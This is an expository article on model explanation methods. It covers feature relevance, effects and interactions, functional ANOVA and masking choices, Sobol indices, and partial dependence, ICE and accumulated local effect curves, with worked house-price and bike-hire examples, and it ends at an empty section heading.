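# Feature relevance, feature effects and feature interactions: what model explanation methods measure

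## Three questions to ask of a trained model

A machine learning model makes a prediction about a case from a list of its features. The features of a house might be its size and location, and those of one hour at a bicycle-hire scheme might be the time of day, the temperature and whether it is a working day. The prediction is a number, such as a price, a count of rentals or the probability that a borrower defaults. Explainable AI, or interpretable machine learning, is the field that tries to make such models understandable to people, often by measuring how each feature bears on the prediction.

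For this purpose, a trained model is a function f that maps feature values x1, …, xp to a prediction f(x1, …, xp). Training has fixed this function, so an explanation of f describes the model and only indirectly the world. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, point out that analysts often want to learn about the world, and that an interpretation can then be no better than the underlying model.

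People ask three different questions about a trained model, and a real example shows how they differ. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a software package of the same name and applies it to a neural network that predicts hourly rentals in the Capital Bikeshare scheme from eleven features.

*Feature relevance*, which most papers call feature importance, is a single number for how much a feature, such as the hour of the day, matters. In the bicycle model, the hour ranks first of the eleven features. The number doesn't show whether a later hour means more rentals or fewer. "Matter" is also ambiguous. A feature can matter to the predictions, which would vary less without it, or to the model's accuracy, because its errors would grow without the feature. In an overfitted model, these two kinds of relevance can differ greatly.

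How does the prediction change as the hour changes? The *feature effect* is the direction, size and shape of that change. Analysts usually draw it as a curve, with the hour on the horizontal axis and predicted rentals on the vertical axis.

Does the answer depend on the other features? In the bicycle model it does, because the curve for the hour has two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. No single curve, shifted up or down by a fixed amount on working days, can reproduce both patterns. A *feature interaction* is the part of the joint influence of two or more features that is not the sum of their separate influences. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give the usual formal definition. Two features interact in f if one cannot write f as the sum of a function that leaves out the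 first feature and a function that leaves out the second. Multiplication is the familiar case, but sin(x1 + x2) also contains an interaction, because one cannot write it as a function of x1 plus a function of x2.

### One prediction or all of them

Each question can be asked locally or globally. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the forecast for 8 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. A global explanation concerns the model over a population of inputs, such as every hour in two years of records. A global explanation is often an average of local ones. For example, averaging the effect curves for each recorded hour gives a global effect.

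Averaging loses information whenever features interact. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a neural network that rated the sentence "This is not bad" positive. The explanation of that rating gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", because only the two words together produced it. This explanation fits the sentence but is a poor guide to how the network treats "bad" in general. The paper lists this problem among the challenges for its own approach. A flexible model may use a feature in different ways depending on the other features, so local explanations of the same model can contradict one another.

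### Where the coefficients give the answers

In a small regression model one can answer all three questions by looking at the formula. Take two features, x and z, and a product term:

f(x, z) = b + w1·x + w2·z + w3·x·z

The chapter *Feature Interaction* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook introduces the subject with house prices, and the same setting works here. Let x be 1 for a big house and 0 for a small one, and let z be 1 for a good location and 0 for a bad one. Suppose the coefficients, in thousands of euros, are b = 120, w1 = 80, w2 = 30 and w3 = 60. The four possible predictions are then:

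| | Bad location | Good location |
|---|---|---|
| Small house | 120 | 150 |
| Big house | 200 | 290 |

The interaction is w3. A big house in a good location costs 60 more than the base price plus the two separate premiums.

For the effect of size, Tsang and colleagues pass on a rearrangement from the older regression literature:

f(x, z) = (w1 + w3·z)·x + (w2·z + b)

The slope of x is w1 + w3·z, so size adds 80 to the price in a bad location and 140 in a good one. If w3 were zero, size would add the same amount in every location.

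Relevance also depends on how the features vary in the data. If half the houses are big, half have a good location, and the two are independent, then size changes the price by 110 on average and location by 60, so size is more relevant. If nearly every house were big, size would account for very little of the difference between predictions, even though the coefficients would be the same.

Recoding location so that 0 means good and 1 means bad leaves this model's predictions unchanged but raises the coefficient of size from 80 to 140, because that coefficient describes the effect of size when location is 0. The interaction coefficient only changes sign. So once a model contains an interaction, "the effect of size" as a single number depends on a chosen reference point, and much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from different choices of that kind.

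### Where they do not

The bicycle model cannot be read this way. It has three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units, with over 650,000 weights between the hidden layers alone, and none of those weights is specific to the hour of the day. Every feature passes through all the layers and mixes with the others. *Methods Overview*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, states that a single prediction by a neural network can take millions of multiplications, depending on the architecture, and concludes that no human can follow the exact mapping from input to prediction.

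A boosted tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, is unreadable for a different reason. Each tree is easy to follow by itself, but a path through a tree usually tests several features, and each feature's influence is spread over many trees and thresholds. The ensemble becomes readable if every tree is limited to a single split. Each tree then involves only one feature, and adding up all the trees that split on size gives the complete effect of size as a curve. However, such a model cannot contain interactions.

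One can always run the model. Someone who could not see the formula for house prices could still get the four predictions in the table and compute 290 − 200 − 150 + 120 = 60, which recovers w3 exactly. The same calculation would work on a neural network, a tree ensemble or a program nobody has the source code for, since it only requires f to return a number for each input. Researchers call such methods model-agnostic. Effector, for example, accepts any function that maps an array of inputs to predictions.

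Ribeiro and colleagues made the general case for this approach in 2016. Developers can choose whichever model predicts best, since the explanation doesn't constrain the choice. They can later replace the model and keep the same form of explanation, or compare two very different models on equal terms. The explanation can also use different features from the model, such as words when the model uses numerical codes for words.

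They also conceded that some settings require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there however much one can learn by querying it. They saw little reason to give up a simple model's transparency when it predicts equally well. Molnar, König and colleagues caution that these methods will run on any model and any data, and that their output gives no sign when something is wrong.

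### How the three came apart

The three quantities have separate histories. Effects go back to linear regression in the early nineteenth century, where a feature's weight is its effect. The study of interactions grew out of farming experiments. Tsang and colleagues start their timeline in 1843 with John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert at the Rothamsted station, who used factorial designs, which test all combinations of the treatments. Ronald Fisher argued in the 1920s that only such designs could reveal interactions. Relevance became a routine output of machine learning much later. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) count the importance score built into random forests, published in 2001, among the milestones.

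The current vocabulary took shape around 2019. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) divided model-agnostic methods into those for feature effects and those for feature importance, and both 2020 papers by Molnar and his co-authors kept the division. Interactions had no category of their own and were treated mainly as a problem, because they can make an average curve misleading or distort an importance score.

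The 2021 survey by Tsang and colleagues treated feature interactions as something to explain in their own right. Tsang and colleagues argued that the most popular methods look at features one at a time and never at the shared importance of a group. They were right that a user of these methods could not find out which features interact, but the claim is slightly too strong. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much the model's error rises, does reflect the feature's interactions, though it cannot separate them from the rest of the feature's influence. The threefold division is now common enough to serve as background. *IMEX Interaction-Based Model Explanation* (2026) sorts earlier work into methods that identify relevant variables, methods that split a prediction into additive contributions, and methods that quantify interactions.

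The names are much less settled than the distinction. For example, SHAP, a widely used method that divides one prediction among the features, has been described in all of these terms: importance, relevance and effect. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it as a way to give each feature an "importance value for a particular prediction". The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) discusses it under "feature relevance". Molnar, König and colleagues class it as an effect method in their overview chart, but in the next section they recommend "SHAP importance" for ranking features.

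SHAP can reasonably be called either a relevance method or an effect method. For a single prediction it returns signed numbers, which show direction as well as size, so it resembles an effect method. Averaging the sizes over many predictions, ignoring the signs, produces a ranking by relevance. Labels for interactions are just as loose. *Methods Overview* lists the H-statistic, a measure of interaction strength, under feature effects, while *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) treats the influence of pairs of features as "second-order feature relevance". Because the labels vary, it is safer to classify a method by what it computes.

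### Four stages

Scholbeck and colleagues found that the main model-agnostic methods all share four stages: sampling, intervention, prediction and aggregation (SIPA). Partial dependence, for example, is the average prediction when one feature, such as the hour of the day in the bicycle model, is set to a chosen value and the others keep their observed values.

| Stage | Partial dependence (an effect) | Permutation importance (a relevance) |
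|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Draw a set of recorded hours | Draw a set of recorded hours, with their true rental counts |
| Intervention | Set the time to 8 a.m. in every row and leave the other features alone | Shuffle the time column across the rows |
| Prediction | Run the model on the altered rows | Run the model on the original and the altered rows |
| Aggregation | Average the predictions, then repeat for the other times of day to get a curve | Compute the average error on each set and subtract |

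Other methods vary the details. Leaving out the final average turns the left-hand column into a local method, with one curve for each row. LIME, the method behind the "not bad" explanation, gets the model's predictions for points near one case and fits a small, readable model to them. Scholbeck and colleagues admit that this is a special case but count the fitting as aggregation. Some relevance measures are the standard deviation of an effect curve, which is zero when the curve is flat, so relevance in those methods is an effect with one more step of aggregation. The paper does not cover interaction measures, but the calculation with four house prices follows the same pattern: pick a case, change one feature, then the other, then both, predict each time, and combine the results.

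The scheme is useful mainly because it shows where two methods that seem to do the same job can differ. The prediction stage is almost mechanical, but the intervention stage can create unrealistic data. For example, shuffling the time of day can put 3 a.m. in a row with the temperature of a warm afternoon, and the model will return a prediction for that row even though the training data contained nothing like it. Scholbeck and colleagues note that partial dependence has this problem, known as extrapolation, whenever features are correlated. At the aggregation stage, effects in opposite directions can cancel out.

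### A model with known answers

With a real neural network there is no independent way to tell whether a method has given the right answer. A small artificial model gets around this, because one can check every result against the formula. Take four features and

f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4

X1 is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X2 and X3 are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Given X3, X4 is normal with mean X3 and variance 1. X1, X2 and the pair (X3, X4) are independent of one another.

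X1 and X2 affect the prediction only together, because neither has a term of its own. Raising X1 raises the prediction when X2 is 1 and lowers it by the same amount when X2 is −1, and the two cases are equally common. This interaction is more extreme than the one in the house price example, where a bigger house always cost more and the location only changed how much more.

X3 and X4 are the reverse case. They are correlated but do not interact. Without an interaction, their part of the formula looks like an ordinary regression. X4 tends to be high when X3 is 1 and low when X3 is −1, so a row with X3 = 1 and X4 = −3 almost never occurs, but f still returns a prediction for it.

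People often confuse interaction, which is a property of the function, with correlation, which is a property of the data. This model has one pair of features that interact and a different pair that are correlated, so when a method gives a strange answer about one of the pairs, it is clear which property is responsible.

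## One decomposition that contains all three

One can write any function of several features as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, a function of each single feature, a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all of them. Statisticians call this sum the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition and its terms the components. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) credits the classical version to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. Feature effects, interactions and relevance can all be derived from this sum. The components are easy to compute when the features are independent, but there are several versions of the decomposition for correlated features, and researchers disagree about which one an explanation should use.

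### Building it from masked predictions

To build the components, we need the model's prediction from only some of the features. A trained model usually can't run with missing inputs, so we mask the other features by replacing their values. If S is the set of features we keep, F_S is the average prediction when those features keep their values and the others take values from across the dataset.

In the house price model, suppose again that half the houses are big, half have a good location, and size and location are independent. Masking both features gives the overall average, 190. Keeping only size gives 245 for a big house and 135 for a small one. Keeping only location gives 220 for a good one and 160 for a bad one. Keeping both gives the original four predictions.

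The component f_S is whatever F_S contains beyond the smaller components inside it:

f_S(x) = F_S(x) − the sum of f_T(x) over all sets T strictly inside S

The constant is 190. The component of size is 245 − 190 = 55 for a big house, and the component of location is 220 − 190 = 30 for a good location. For a big house in a good location, the component of the pair is 290 − 190 − 55 − 30 = 15.

| House | Constant | Size | Location | Size and location | Prediction |
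|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, bad location | 190 | −55 | −30 | 15 | 120 |
| Small, good location | 190 | −55 | 30 | −15 | 150 |
| Big, bad location | 190 | 55 | −30 | −15 | 200 |
| Big, good location | 190 | 55 | 30 | 15 | 290 |

Each row adds up to the prediction for any model, because the last component is defined as the remainder. The drawback is that p features produce 2^p components, which is 2,048 for the bicycle model with its eleven features.

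The component for a single feature, as a function of that feature's value, is its main effect. The components for two or more features are the interactions. The regression formula's coefficient of 60 can be recovered from the interaction component as 15 − (−15) − (−15) + 15. Relevance summarizes how large the components are. For one house, their sizes are the numbers in its row, and for the model as a whole, they are the variances of the columns.

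A feature usually appears in many components, so its relevance score also depends on how many of them the score includes. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2025) calls a feature's influence pure if it excludes interactions, partial if it includes a share of them, and full if it includes them whole. The paper sorts most of the common explanation methods by this choice and by the kind of masking they use. To measure relevance to accuracy, it applies the same subtractions to the model's average error instead of its predictions.

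### Splitting the variance

If the features are independent, every component except the constant averages to zero and is uncorrelated with every other component. The variances then add up:

Var(f(X)) = the sum of σ²_S over all non-empty sets S, where σ²_S = Var(f_S(X))

In the house model, the decomposition is 4,150 = 3,025 + 900 + 225. Size alone accounts for 73 percent of the variance in predicted prices, location alone for 22 percent and their interaction for 5 percent.

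Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', are sums of these variances. Many authors divide them by the total variance to express them as shares of it.

- The first-order index of feature i is σ²_i, the variance of its main effect.
- The total index of feature i is the sum of σ²_T over all sets T that contain i.
- The superset index of a set S is the sum of σ²_T over all sets T that contain the whole of S.

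Size has a first-order index of 73 percent and a total index of 78 percent. The difference of 5 percentage points is the variance from its interaction with location. The total indices of size and location sum to 105 percent because each includes this interaction in full. The superset index of the pair is also 5 percent, since there is no third feature to form a larger interaction with them.

The gap between a feature's first-order index and its total index can be as large as the total index itself. In the artificial four-feature model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, the only component that involves X1 is 3·x1·x2. X1 therefore has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 9, out of a total variance of 22. Someone who ranked the features by first-order indices would conclude that X1 and X2 are useless.

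### Three kinds of masking

So far, the masked features have taken their values from the data as a whole. Fumagalli and colleagues compared this option with two others and showed that each gives a different decomposition.

Baseline masking: F_S(x) = f(x_S, b), where b holds fixed reference values for the masked features.

Marginal masking: F_S(x) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where X_rest comes from the data at large, whatever values the features in S have.

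Conditional masking: F_S(x) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where the masked features take only values that go with x_S.

Baseline masking needs the least computation, with one call to the model for each set S, but the components depend on the baseline b. Changing the baseline from a small house in a bad location to a small house in a good one raises the size component of a big house from 80 to 140, just as recoding location raised the coefficient. In the four-feature model, a baseline of X2 = 1 turns part of the interaction into a main effect of 3·x1, and a baseline of X2 = −1 makes it −3·x1. Using the mean of X2, 0, as the baseline avoids this, although X2 is never 0.

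Marginal masking uses the whole data set instead of one reference case. For a single feature, F_S is the partial dependence curve. This method preserves correlations among the masked features, because their values come from the same row, but it removes the correlation between masked and kept features.

Conditional masking preserves both. If X3 = 1, the replacement values for X4 centre on 1, as they do in the data. But conditional masking is also much harder to carry out. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so one has to approximate the masked prediction separately for each set of kept features.

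Fumagalli and colleagues prove that marginal and conditional masking are identical when features are independent. When features are correlated, baseline and marginal masking can lead to extrapolation. *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives an example from French motor insurance. Drivers aged 18 to 23 rarely have a bonus-malus score near 50, the level typical of drivers over 35, because it takes years to move away from the reference level of 100. Marginal masking still gives young drivers that score, so the model's predictions for them are based on almost no training data.

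Rozenfeld also worked out how large this problem can be in a model with two features, where X1 is standard normal and X2 is 1 if X1 is positive and 0 otherwise. The model predicts x1 when x1 is negative and 2·x1 when it is positive. It can be written as the formula x1 + x1·x2, as a decision tree that splits on X2 first and then only on X1, or as a tree that never uses X2. The three versions agree on every input that can occur, apart from the trees' approximation error. They differ on impossible inputs such as x1 = −2 with x2 = 1, where the formula continues its straight line and the first tree's prediction stays flat. Rozenfeld computed Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features. At x1 = −2, his formulas give X2 a value of 0.30 in the first version, −0.90 in the second and 0 in the third. So the sign of a feature's contribution can depend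 on the model's predictions for inputs that cannot occur.

### An interaction that is not in the formula

The four-feature model shows what conditional masking does instead.

| Features | Component, marginal masking | Component, conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 and X2 | 3·x1·x2 | 3·x1·x2 |
| X3 | x3 | 3·x3 |
| X4 | 2·x4 | 2·x4 + tanh(x4) |
| X3 and X4 | 0 | −2·x3 − tanh(x4) |

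Marginal masking returns the terms of the formula. Conditional masking does the same for X1 and X2, which are independent. For X3, it gives an expected prediction of x3 + 2·x3 = 3·x3, because X4 averages x3 when X3 = x3. For X4, it adds the average of X3 given X4. A large positive x4 almost certainly comes from a row with X3 = 1, and a large negative one from a row with X3 = −1. The average, calculated from the two normal densities, is tanh(x4), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

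The main effect of X3 includes part of X4's effect, and the main effect of X4 includes part of X3's, so together they count some of the effect twice. The components must still add up to x3 + 2·x4, so the component for the pair subtracts the excess and equals −2·x3 − tanh(x4). By the usual formal definition, this is not an interaction, because it is a function of x3 plus a function of x4. Fumagalli and colleagues derive a similar term for a linear function of two correlated normal features.

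The variance decomposition also fails. The prediction has a variance of 22, but the variances of the marginal components sum to 18 because they omit the covariance between X3 and 2·X4. The variances of the conditional components sum to about 37.3.

A conditional component of two features can therefore reflect either synergy or redundancy. Synergy is a joint influence that comes from the model, like the product of X1 and X2. Redundancy is overlap in the data, where two features carry some of the same information. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) separates the two by the covariance between the component and the whole prediction, which is positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. This covariance is 9 for X1 and X2 and about −8.55 for X3 and X4. It is negative for X3 and X4 because knowing X3 alone accounts for 9 units of the variance and knowing X4 alone for about 12.55, but knowing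 both accounts for only 13, about 8.55 less than the sum.

The test works well on this model because no two features both interact and correlate with each other. When two features do both, the covariance conflates interaction and correlation in a single number, as Enouen and Liu warn.

### A noise feature with a high score

Fumagalli and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how far redundancy can distort relevance. They used a different model with four features, here Z1 to Z4, all normal with mean 0 and variance 1:

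2·Z1 + 2·Z2 + 2·Z3 + Z1·Z2 + Z1·Z2·Z3

Z4 does not appear in it. They gave every pair of features the same correlation, either 0, 0.5 or 0.9. For each value, they drew 10,000 samples, added a little noise to the target and fitted a regression with exactly the right terms, so the fitted model was almost perfect. They then explained the prediction for a case where all four features equal 1, and averaged the results over 30 repetitions. For conditional masking they used the true conditional distributions, so errors in estimating those distributions cannot explain the results.

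They reported the results as bar charts, but one can also calculate the exact pure influence from the formula:

| Correlation | Z1 and Z2, marginal | Z3, marginal | Z4, marginal | Z1, Z2 and Z3, conditional | Z4, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.9 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Under conditional masking with a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature, Z4, scores nearly the same as the three features that the model uses. This is not an error in the method, because if we know only that Z4 is 1, the other features are probably near 1 too, and the prediction is probably high.

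Marginal masking gives Z4 an influence of exactly zero, but correlation still affects its result for Z3. The influence of Z3 rises from 2 to 2.9 because Z3 multiplies Z1·Z2, whose average equals their correlation. Baseline masking at the mean gives 2, 2, 2 and 0 for Z1 to Z4, regardless of correlation.

Correlation has the opposite effect if one starts from the full prediction and conditionally masks a single feature. For Z1, the change is 4 when the features are independent and about 0.14 at a correlation of 0.9, because the other three features then largely determine its value. So with correlated features, conditional masking can make every feature look important if one adds features to an empty set, or dispensable if one removes them from the complete set.

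### Choosing one decomposition when features are correlated

Even without any masking, a function can be split into a sum of components in more than one way. Adding any function of x3 to the main effect of X3 and subtracting it from the component of X3 and X4 leaves the sum unchanged. For independent features, the decomposition becomes unique if each component must average to zero over each of its own features. Correlated features need another rule, and the marginal and conditional decompositions use different rules from each other.

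Giles Hooker proposed a third in 2007. It keeps the most useful property of the independent case, which is that an interaction contains nothing a smaller component could have expressed. The components must reproduce f with the least squared error, subject to hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each f_S to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of the features in S. The interaction −2·x3 − tanh(x4) violates this constraint because it is strongly correlated with x3. The components x3 and 2·x4, with no interaction, satisfy it, so Hooker's rule agrees with the formula and with marginal masking on the four-feature model. They differ when correlated features also interact, because Hooker's rule then moves into the main effects whatever part of the interaction single-feature functions can reproduce on the data.

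The constraint applies only to nested sets, so the main effects of X3 and X4 may still be correlated, and the variances of the components need not add up to the total variance. The components are also harder to compute than by repeated subtraction, because they have to satisfy a system of coupled equations. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) notes that they can no longer be computed one at a time, starting from the smallest sets.

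Until recently, there was no explicit description of the functions that can serve as a component. Ferrere and colleagues supply one for continuous features that lie in a bounded range. For each set S, they take products of Legendre polynomials (a standard family of curves), with one polynomial for each feature in S, and divide them by the joint density of those features. Because of this division, the density cancels when one averages over the data, leaving an ordinary integral of polynomials that average to zero, so the components are hierarchically orthogonal.

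They prove that these functions form a Riesz basis, so every function of finite variance is a unique and stable combination of them. The functions belonging to S span the space that contains Hooker's f_S, and when the features are independent, the result is the classical decomposition. Computing the components is therefore a regression problem with one coefficient for each basis function.

The theorem requires a density that stays above some positive number everywhere in the range, so that no region of feature values is empty. The region of young drivers with a bonus-malus of 50 is nearly empty. If X2 is always an exact copy of X1, the functions x1 and x2 are the same on the data, and no rule about the data can determine which of them the model uses. Ferrere and colleagues describe their estimator as a proof of concept. They leave to later work how fast it converges and how much the error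 in the estimated densities matters.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over masking began with SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee defined with conditional masking but computed with marginal masking, as an approximation that assumes independent features. Other researchers tried to improve the approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued instead that the definition was wrong and should have used marginal masking.

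Their example is a model f(x1, x2) = x1, on data where the two features are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model ignores X2, but conditional masking gives X2 a main effect of x2 − 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/4 or −1/4. Under marginal masking, both are zero. Their general argument is causal and distinguishes the true features of a person or object from the numbers someone feeds into the program. These inputs cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features. To find out what one input does, one sets it by hand and leaves the others alone. Setting it by hand breaks its dependence on the other inputs, so their values should be drawn from the whole dataset, as in marginal masking.

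*shapr* (2025), which presents a software package for conditional Shapley values, argues instead for conditional masking. It objects that marginal masking evaluates the model at implausible combinations of features absent from its training data, where its output has little practical relevance. Enouen and Liu also prefer conditional masking, because they think the alternatives give too much weight to the algebra of the model and too little to the statistics of the data.

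The two sides disagree about Rozenfeld's three equivalent models. A defender of marginal masking can reply that the models are three different functions, which is why their scores differ. This is a good answer for someone auditing the program, who may want to know how it handles a strange input, but it won't satisfy someone who cares only about the cases that occur, where the three models are indistinguishable.

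Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right kind of masking depends on the application. They tried both kinds on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to their means, one by one in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because the model is linear in the log odds of default, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in log odds from resetting it to its mean. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without changing the others.

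Their second case, which is about the world, uses gene expression data from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional masking recovered more of the 40 true genes at each position in the ranking because it gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. They also found that a different regression penalty, the elastic net, makes the model spread its weight over correlated genes, and marginal masking then reflects the correlations better too. If the goal is to learn about the world, changing the model may work as well as changing the masking.

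Giving credit to unused features could also show that a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers left out on purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional masking still gave the index a score because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They concede that a plain correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

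Marginal masking is the better default for explaining a model, provided one checks for extrapolation. Conditional masking instead shows what we can infer about the prediction from a feature's value. *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability* (Enouen and Liu, 2026) attributes many unnecessary debates to confusion between these two aims.

Conditional masking, though called "true to the data", also doesn't reliably show the effect of changing a feature in the world. Suppose X3 causes X4 in the four-feature example. Changing X3 from −1 to 1 then raises X4 by 2 on average and the prediction by 6, which agrees with the conditional component 3·x3. Changing X4 doesn't affect X3, so its effect on the prediction is 2·x4, but the conditional component is 2·x4 + tanh(x4). If X4 caused X3, 3·x3 would be wrong instead. The correlation is the same in both cases, and no kind of masking can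 distinguish them.

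## Measuring how a prediction changes with a feature

One measures a feature's effect by changing its value and recording the prediction. The other features also need values, and methods for drawing effect curves differ mainly in how they choose those values. For the four-feature model, f = 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, this choice determines whether X1 appears to have a strong effect or none, and whether an effect of X3 is attributed to X4.

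### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced both a way of building tree ensembles and the effect curve that most people now use to read them. That curve is partial dependence, the average prediction with feature j set to a value x in every row:

PD_j(x) = E[f(x, X_rest)], estimated by the average of f(x, x_rest) over the n rows of data

Computing a curve with K points requires K·n runs of the model. The curve is F_S from the decomposition, with marginal masking and only one feature kept, so subtracting the average prediction leaves that feature's main effect.

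In the four-feature model, the curve for X4 is therefore 2·x4. The curve for X1 is flat because it equals 3·x1 times the average of X2, and that average is zero.

Friedman showed that partial dependence fully describes the effect of a feature that does not interact with any other. In one example, he modeled income using 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Trees with a single split predicted about as well as larger ones, so he used single-split trees, which cannot represent interactions. The partial dependence curves for the 13 features therefore describe the model completely.

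He made the same claim for a model that multiplies a function of the feature by a function of the other features, because the curves for all cases then have the same shape. But the claim fails when the second function averages zero, as in the product 3·X1·X2. The average curve is the shared shape times that average, so it is zero everywhere.

Partial dependence also extrapolates when features are correlated. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016; journal version by Apley and Zhu, 2020) demonstrates this with a 100-leaf regression tree fitted to 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. The outcome was exactly x1 + x2². The partial dependence at x1 = 0.2 averages the tree's predictions over every x2 in the data, including values near 1 that never occur with such a small x1. The tree's predictions for those combinations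 were far too high, so the left end of the partial dependence curve was too.

### One curve for each case

The flat curve for X1 is an average of lines that are not flat. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing the individual lines. Each line, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, shows how the prediction for one row of data changes as feature j varies and the row's other features stay fixed. Partial dependence is the average of these curves over all rows.

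In the four-feature model, the individual curves for X1 are straight lines with a slope of 3 in rows where X2 is 1 and −3 in rows where X2 is −1. Their heights also vary with x3 + 2·x4. The curves for X4 all have a slope of 2 and differ only in height. Parallel curves mean that the feature does not interact with any other feature in the model, which cannot be learned from their average alone.

Differences in height can make it hard to see whether curves are parallel, so Goldstein and colleagues suggested two variants. Centred curves all start from zero at a common point, usually the smallest observed value, and fan out only if there is an interaction. Derivative curves show the slope instead of the prediction, so curves that were parallel coincide. The standard deviation of the slopes at each point shows where along the axis the interaction is strongest.

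ICE curves use the same artificial rows as partial dependence, so they extrapolate in the same way. But marking each curve at the row's actual feature value makes the extrapolation visible. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a neural network that predicted tasters' ratings of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted rating fell as pH rose from its lowest values, then began to climb. None of the marks lay on the climbing part, so the data contained no such wines, and the climb probably came from the network applying the pattern of stronger wines to weaker ones.

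With thousands of rows, the curves also cover each other. *VINE*, a 2019 paper on visualizing interactions, lists this among the main drawbacks of the method. The usual response is to draw only a sample of the curves.

### Averaging over similar cases

One way to avoid artificial rows is to use only real ones. A marginal plot shows, for each value x, the average prediction for the rows whose feature j is close to x:

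M_j(x) = E[f(X) | X_j = x]

A marginal plot is conditional masking with a single feature kept. The name is confusing because the method uses the conditional distribution of the other features, while partial dependence uses the marginal one. Some software also calls partial dependence plots marginal plots.

For the four-feature model, the plot gives the conditional main effects from the decomposition, which are 3·x3 for X3 and 2·x4 + tanh(x4) for X4. At x4 = 2, the plot for X4 is at 4.96 instead of 4, and the extra 0.96 comes from X3.

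Friedman considered this kind of average in 2001 and rejected it on those grounds. Apley compares the problem to omitted variable bias in regression, where a coefficient absorbs the influence of a correlated variable missing from the model. The plot shows only what prediction to expect for a case with a given value of the feature.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's solution keeps the real neighbours of the marginal plot but averages changes in the prediction instead of the prediction itself. For a smooth model, the accumulated local effect (ALE) is

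ALE_j(x) = the integral, from the lowest value of feature j up to x, of E[slope of f in feature j | X_j = z] dz, minus a constant

To estimate it, we divide the feature's range into intervals. For each row in an interval, we run the model once with the feature set to the interval's upper boundary and once with it set to the lower boundary, keeping everything else unchanged. We average the differences between the two predictions within each interval, then add up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

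One example is a model that predicts a house's price by multiplying its size by the local price per square metre. The data contain six houses, and the larger ones are in cheaper areas. All prices are in thousands of euros.

| Interval | Houses | Change in prediction across the interval | Average change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 m² | 60 m² at 6 per m²; 90 m² at 4 | 300; 200 | 250 | 250 |
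| 100 to 150 m² | 110 m² at 4; 140 m² at 3 | 200; 150 | 175 | 425 |
| 150 to 200 m² | 160 m² at 3; 190 m² at 1 | 150; 50 | 100 | 525 |

The running total is the curve, which starts at 0 for 50 m². The last step is to centre the curve by subtracting its average over the six houses, which is 400 if we assign each house the total at the end of its interval. The centred curve runs from −400 at 50 m² to 125 at 200 m².

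A marginal plot of the same houses would show average predictions of 360, 430 and 335 for the three intervals. The average falls in the last interval because the largest houses are in the cheapest areas, even though a larger size raises the predicted price of every house. This does not affect the differences in the table, since each one compares predictions for the same house at different sizes in the same area.

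The same cancellation happens for X1 in the four-feature model. Moving X1 from one end of an interval to the other changes the prediction by 3 times the interval's width in half the rows and by −3 times the width in the other half. These changes average to zero in every interval, so the accumulated curve is flat, like the partial dependence curve. Moving X4 across an interval changes every row's prediction by twice the width, whatever X3 is, so its accumulated curve is 2·x4.

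Extrapolation mostly disappears because each row moves only to the ends of its own interval. The 60 m² house never becomes a 200 m² house in the most expensive area, as it would under partial dependence. In Apley's test with 200 points near a line, the accumulated curves stayed close to the true effects where partial dependence had failed. However, wider intervals allow more extrapolation. A feature with two values, such as X3, has only one interval, and moving a row with X4 = −3 from X3 = −1 to X3 = 1 creates a case that almost never occurs.

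### Choosing the intervals and reading the curve

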